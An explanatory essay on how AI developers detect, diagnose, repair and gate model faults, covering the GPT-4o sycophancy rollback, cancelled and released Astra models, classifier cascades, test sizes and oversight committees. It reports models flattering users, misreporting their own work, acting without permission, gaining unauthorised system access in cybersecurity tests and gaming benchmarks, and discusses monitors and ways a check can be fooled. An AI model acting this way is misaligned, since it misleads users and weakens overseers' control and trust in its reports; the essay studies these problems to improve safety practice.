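The warning was much too weak to justify retraining. Testers who disliked the tone had not shown which behaviour was at fault, let alone which of the combined changes had caused it. If a training change based on such a complaint had one chance in three of fixing the right thing, the running example's 40% threshold for a repair would triple to 120%, so the change would never be worth making.

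### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained straight away. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

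The evidence for a repair was now much stronger, but restoring the previous version was still safer than training the model against sycophancy, as A3 does. A newly trained model can have side effects that nobody has seen, whereas the previous version had been in public use since late March and OpenAI already knew a good deal about how it behaved. The main drawback of restoring it was losing whatever the update had improved, and OpenAI could estimate that loss by comparing two models it already had. OpenAI also didn't need to know which change had caused the fault, since the rollback removed all of them.

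The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the sycophancy that HH had added but left the sycophancy already in GG.

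That may have mattered more than the five days of HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. They describe harmful conversations from March through the summer. A count of cases can't show how many would have happened with a less flattering model, but these cases suggest that OpenAI was too quick to treat the previous version as safe.

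Withdrawing a model also gets harder the longer people have used it. HH was available for only a few days, so few people had come to depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, after more than a year of use, but restored it because users objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that some of them needed more time to move existing work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

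### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a software outage. It included several commitments:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
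- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that OpenAI acted on the first of these came in September 2026, when it cancelled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks unaided. But it was less honest than the model before it about what it had and had not done, and more likely to act without permission. In April 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but this time it found the regression before any user did and gave up a more capable model because of it.

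The GPT-6.1 decision was easier in one respect, because the model had done poorly on alignment tests and those results supported the researchers' concerns. In April 2025, the quantitative results supported release, and only the testers' impressions counted against it. OpenAI promised to stop a launch in that situation too, but the GPT-6.1 cancellation doesn't show that it would.

There is less evidence about sycophancy testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the April episode led OpenAI to speed up work on sycophancy tests, which Anthropic had had since 2022. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of deception towards users and simulated conversations about mental health, but no heading for sycophancy in the chapters on safety, health and alignment, though OpenAI may test for it under another name. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH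 also remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI does not treat every regression as a reason to cancel a release. In November 2026, less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the faults OpenAI disclosed. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly offset by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

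Publishing these faults fits the promise to explain known limitations. The release also shows that even when tests detect a regression in time, someone still has to decide how large a regression is acceptable. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explains that this is hard because a model that stops too often to ask permission is lazy, but one that never stops will exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 had become less lazy but worse at asking permission, so a developer who looked only at the first result would have thought the repair had succeeded.

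## How to build and gate a pipeline that finds and repairs

OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery after releasing the update, and of GPT-6.1's dishonesty before releasing the model. The difference came from which tests the company ran and whether it let the results stop a launch. A developer that regularly finds and repairs faults has to decide both in advance. The table gives one way to do this, based on the cases so far.

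| Stage | Error that matters most | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Broad search | Missing a real fault | A cheap detector, set to flag generously |
| Independent confirmation | Accepting a false report | A person, or a test that uses different evidence |
| Diagnosis | Blaming the wrong cause | Researchers, after testing rival explanations |
| Choice of remedy | Changing more than the fault requires | The team responsible for the model |
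| Repair on a copy | Improving the score without fixing the fault | An automated score, with limits on side effects |
| Tests for side effects | Missing damage elsewhere | People who did not make the repair, using limits set beforehand |
| Limited release | Missing harm that appears only in real use | Monitors that can pause the model, and people who read the alerts |
| Rollback | Waiting too long | Whoever is on duty, without further approval |

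The action threshold rises from limited release onwards, because mistakes then reach users.

### A cheap search followed by a careful one

A fault that the search misses never reaches the later stages. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search that year for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

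This arrangement is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a step that needed little compute rejected most of the negative examples and left the doubtful ones to steps that needed more.

Anthropic has also used a cascade to block dangerous exchanges with its models. Its original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In the newer system, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe monitors every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

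The newer system refuses 0.05% of queries in ordinary use. Its extra computing cost is about one fortieth that of a single classifier that examines every exchange, and one eighth that of an earlier two-stage design. The two-stage design added 27.8% to the cost of running the model, so the newer system adds about 3.5%. The saving comes from how seldom the expensive classifier runs:

extra cost = cost of the probe + share of exchanges passed on × cost of the classifier

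Suppose the probe adds 0.5% to the compute for an exchange and the classifier adds 50%. If the probe sends 6% of exchanges to the classifier, the average added compute is 0.5% + 0.06 × 50%, or 3.5%. If the classifier then wrongly blocks one in 100 of the harmless exchanges it sees, users lose about 0.06% of their answers, compared with 6% if the probe did the blocking alone.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks, because the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. If mistakes are independent, a 0.05% chance of refusal on each query gives a ten-query conversation about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal. Mistakes probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figure lower. The earlier two-stage design refused slightly fewer queries, 0.036%, so the large saving in compute came with a few more refusals.

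A cascade can't recover what its low-compute first stage misses. If the probe catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 90%. Lowering the probe's threshold until it catches 99% raises this to 94% but gives the classifier more exchanges to check. For the same reason, a search for faults should begin with a low threshold and leave precision to the confirmation stage.

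When this system makes a mistake, one user loses one answer. A developer who wants to change the weights needs stronger evidence than a classifier's output.

### Diagnosis and the least permanent remedy

A confirmed failure can have several possible causes. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez gives the example of a medical model that advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient. A part of the network that is active for this patient might detect old age or risk factors in general. Researchers can find out which by testing the model on young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. A developer who mistook a risk detector for an age detector and removed it to correct a bias against older patients would also remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

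Once the cause is reasonably clear, the developer should choose the least permanent fix that works. A developer can change a system prompt within hours and change it back just as fast. It can also adjust a classifier's threshold or restore an earlier version of the model. Anthropic has studied confining dual-use knowledge to separate modules during training, so that a developer could switch them on or off later. A developer can undo fine-tuning, fact editing or unlearning by returning to saved weights, but then loses any improvements made since. Undoing the filtering of training data is harder still, because the developer has to train the model again.

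Reversibility is valuable because side effects are hard to predict. Suppose a fault is certain and repairing it brings a benefit of 100, but the side effects are equally likely to do a harm of 10 or 120. A permanent repair then has an expected gain of 35. If the developer checked for side effects and, in the worse case, undid the repair after a tenth of the time it would otherwise have stayed in place, the loss in that case would be 2 instead of 20, and the expected gain would rise to 44.

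But temporary remedies are often weaker. Examples in the prompt removed much less of Qwen's sycophancy than A3's fine-tuning did. Attackers may also get around an instruction more easily than a change to the weights. So a prompt may be enough for an irritating habit, or for a few days while the developer prepares a stronger fix.

### Barez's case for permanent corrections

Barez prefers permanent changes. In the proposed system, a doctor asks a medical model why it gave some advice, and an "investigator" model reads the medical model's activations to answer. If the doctor objects to part of the reasoning, an agent tries several repairs and measures how often each one fixes the problem and how it affects related and unrelated abilities. The doctor sees the predicted results and approves a repair, which the agent then applies to the weights.

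Next, the system checks whether the fault is gone, whether the model's general ability has fallen, and whether the fault has returned in another form. For example, a model that no longer relies on a patient's age might start relying on their date of birth.

Predicting side effects before anyone approves a repair is useful because it informs the decision and tests the diagnosis. If the measured side effects differ from the predicted ones, the diagnosis was probably wrong, even when the damage is small. Barez also proposes introducing side effects on purpose to measure what share of them the checks catch. Repair studies seldom report this recall.

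The argument for changing the weights permanently is that prompts are easy to override and unsuited to repeated changes, while a weight change helps every later patient. Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound, and relies on the checks and continued monitoring to limit this. But small losses can pass every check. If each of 50 corrections lowers general accuracy by 0.2 points, the model loses 10 points in all, though each loss is too small for a test of practical size to detect. The developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed original as well as with the previous version, and set a limit on the total loss.

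The doctor is also the wrong person to approve a change for everyone. A doctor can judge whether the model gives too much weight to age, but has no special knowledge of how the repair affects the model's answers about law or programming. Even within medicine, a correction prompted by one patient may be wrong for others.

One of the proposed checks isn't independent of the repair, because both rely on the investigator's answers. The agent can change the weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. The system then confirms the repair by asking the investigator the same kind of question on test cases. Training may have led the medical model to produce activations that the investigator reads as "No" while hair colour still affects its advice. A better check is to change only the hair colour in a set of cases and see whether the advice changes.

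Barez also treats a successful repair as proof that the system found the right part of the network. Wang and Veitch's experiments give strong reason to doubt this, because randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as selected ones.

The agenda reports no results, so nobody yet knows how well the whole system would work. The system records every correction as a question and answer, and Barez proposes combining the records of, say, 20 experts to train later models. This could avoid much of the compounding if a developer waited for the combined record before changing the weights. Experts could then catch one another's mistakes, and the model would go through one set of tests instead of 20.

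### How many questions a side-effect test needs

Repairing a copy of the model keeps the original intact for comparison and rollback. The final tests need questions that were not used in the search for a repair, because selection bias inflates the winning repair's score. They also need more questions than most of the repair studies described so far used.

Suppose the original and repaired models each answer half of the questions correctly. The developer accepts a 5% chance of approving a repair that costs a full percentage point, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that costs nothing. The number of questions is

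n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × V / m²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The term m is the loss to rule out, which is 0.01 for one point. V measures how much the difference between the two models' results varies from question to question. If each model answers its own random set of questions, V is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and each model needs about 31,000 questions.

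If both models answer the same questions, most of the variation cancels out, because a hard question is hard for both. V is then roughly the share of questions that only one of the models gets right. If that share is 10%, about 6,200 questions are enough.

| Loss to rule out | Different questions for each model | Same questions, 10% of outcomes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31,000 | 6,200 |
| 2 points | 7,700 | 1,500 |
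| 3 points | 3,400 | 690 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 250 |

Ruling out a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. Checking the one-point limit in A3's acceptance rule would therefore take far more than the roughly 400 questions behind its published scores. The full MMLU has about 14,000, which is enough to rule out a one-point loss as long as the two models' results differ on no more than about a fifth of the questions.

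The answers that changed are worth reading too. If 10% of the 6,200 answers switch between right and wrong and the overall score stays the same, the repair has corrected about 310 answers and made about 310 others wrong. A reviewer who reads the new mistakes may find that most concern the same subject.

Many studies report instead that a repair caused "no significant drop" in the score. This means only that the drop was small enough to be due to chance, and in a small test even a large drop can be. If a repair really lowers the score by three points, and the original and repaired models each answer a different set of 400 questions, the test will show no significant drop 87% of the time. With 100 questions each, the figure is 94%. A developer could therefore make a gate that requires "no significant drop" easier to pass by using fewer questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's capability gate has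 this weakness.

In the calculation behind the table, a repair passes only if the largest plausible loss, given the results, is below the limit. With 400 different questions per model and a one-point limit, even a harmless repair would pass only about 9% of the time, so the developer has a reason to run a larger test.

An overall score can still hide damage in one area, as it did for virology after unlearning. Suppose a developer tests 20 areas separately, and each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless repair. If the results are independent, the repair has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising the chance to 99% per test raises the overall chance to 82%, but this takes nearly 16,000 questions per area with a one-point limit, compared with about 630 with a five-point limit. It therefore makes sense to set a tight limit on the overall score and looser ones for individual areas,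 with extra questions in the areas closest to the repair.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Zero failures in 3,000 trials therefore rules out any rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A model that passes the 3,000-trial test could still have a failure rate just below one in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests.

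A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The developer could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence.

These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, and one way to achieve that is to replay old conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that estimates how an unreleased model will behave after launch by running past conversations through it, with measures to protect users' privacy. Models were less likely to recognise these conversations as tests. A developer could run the original and repaired models on the same conversations and compare their answers, as Pope and colleagues did with free-form answers. The replay is less reliable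 after the first new answer, because the user might have replied to it differently.

### Limited release and rollback

Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of its staff use it under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI withdrew it.

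OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole task instead of judging each action separately. When the monitor detects something suspicious, it can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI resumed limited access and later tuned the system to interrupt people less.

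OpenAI combined a repair to the model with an external monitor. The monitor could be overcautious at first because a false alarm only paused a task. The replay is limited evidence because OpenAI added the safeguards in response to the same incidents. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier actions when it returns to a situation. The weeks of use without a serious failure are better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks they included, so readers can't calculate a maximum failure rate.

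The size of a limited release determines which faults it can reveal. Among 10,000 users, a harm that affects one person in 1,000 should occur about ten times, but one that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring at all. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release.

Rolling back should require less evidence than releasing, because a mistaken rollback usually does much less harm than leaving a harmful model in use. The company should agree in advance on what would trigger a rollback and let the staff on duty carry it out. It should also keep several earlier versions and their test results, since the version OpenAI restored after the GPT-4o update had some of the same fault.

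### Who controls the gates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It trains its most advanced models without internet access and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. These measures mainly protect against what a model might do during development, and they protect against a bad repair only if the repaired model has to pass the reviews again.

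OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case for a repair would have to cover its side effects as well as the original fault.

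Someone also needs the authority to block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The leaders also have commercial reasons to release a model, so the committee's independence matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. This is some evidence that the committee uses its power, though two cases don't show how often it should have.

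Outside reviewers can test the argument itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on a chain of claims, including that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the model passed for a reason that will no longer hold as models improve, and a later model could pass the same tests while being much more dangerous.

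Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. For a November review of a different part of the report, METR had much more access, and Anthropic could remove only nonpublic information. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Outside reviewers can therefore accept a company's overall conclusion and still dispute a judgment that matters for its gates.

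Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit such claims properly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. This objection is strongest for rare and deliberate misbehaviour. Over-refusal and lost maths skills are much easier to measure, so a company has less excuse for leaving them out of its gates.

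Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, and companies might hope to hand more of this judgment to models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Models can still help by checking transcripts or looking for gaps in an argument, but these results don't support letting a model decide which repair plan to approve.

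### When a fix is urgent

Strict gates leave users exposed to the original fault while the developer tests the repair. A company that takes weeks to approve every change may do more harm by waiting than by making a hasty repair.

Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a day and testing the repair takes five days, so waiting allows 50 units of harm. If there is a 10% chance that the tests would reveal and prevent side effects that do 200 units of harm, testing prevents only 20 units on average, and the company should release the repair at once. But suppose it can apply a stopgap, such as a new system prompt or a stricter classifier, that removes 80% of the harm but adds 1 unit a day by annoying users. Waiting then allows 3 units of harm a day, or 15 in all, so it is better to test first.

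Temporary fixes are usually the fastest, so when a fault is urgent, it is often better to use one than to skip the tests for a permanent repair. OpenAI handled GPT-4o's flattery this way. If a fault could help someone make a weapon, a company can let the model wrongly refuse many requests for a few days, or switch off the affected feature.

A stopgap isn't always available. An earlier version may have the same fault or lack a skill that people depend on, and a company can't recall model weights that others have downloaded. Without a stopgap, releasing a partly tested repair may be the best choice if the harm is severe enough. Even then, the company can run the automated tests, which finish quickly when run in parallel, and release the repair to a small group first.

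Companies may also be tempted to call every repair urgent. To guard against this, they can give emergency changes an expiry date, after which the model returns to its earlier state unless the repair has passed the full set of tests. They can also have someone outside the product team decide what counts as an emergency. Slower development is sometimes acceptable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The company also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller experiments gave more evidence that the model would behave well.
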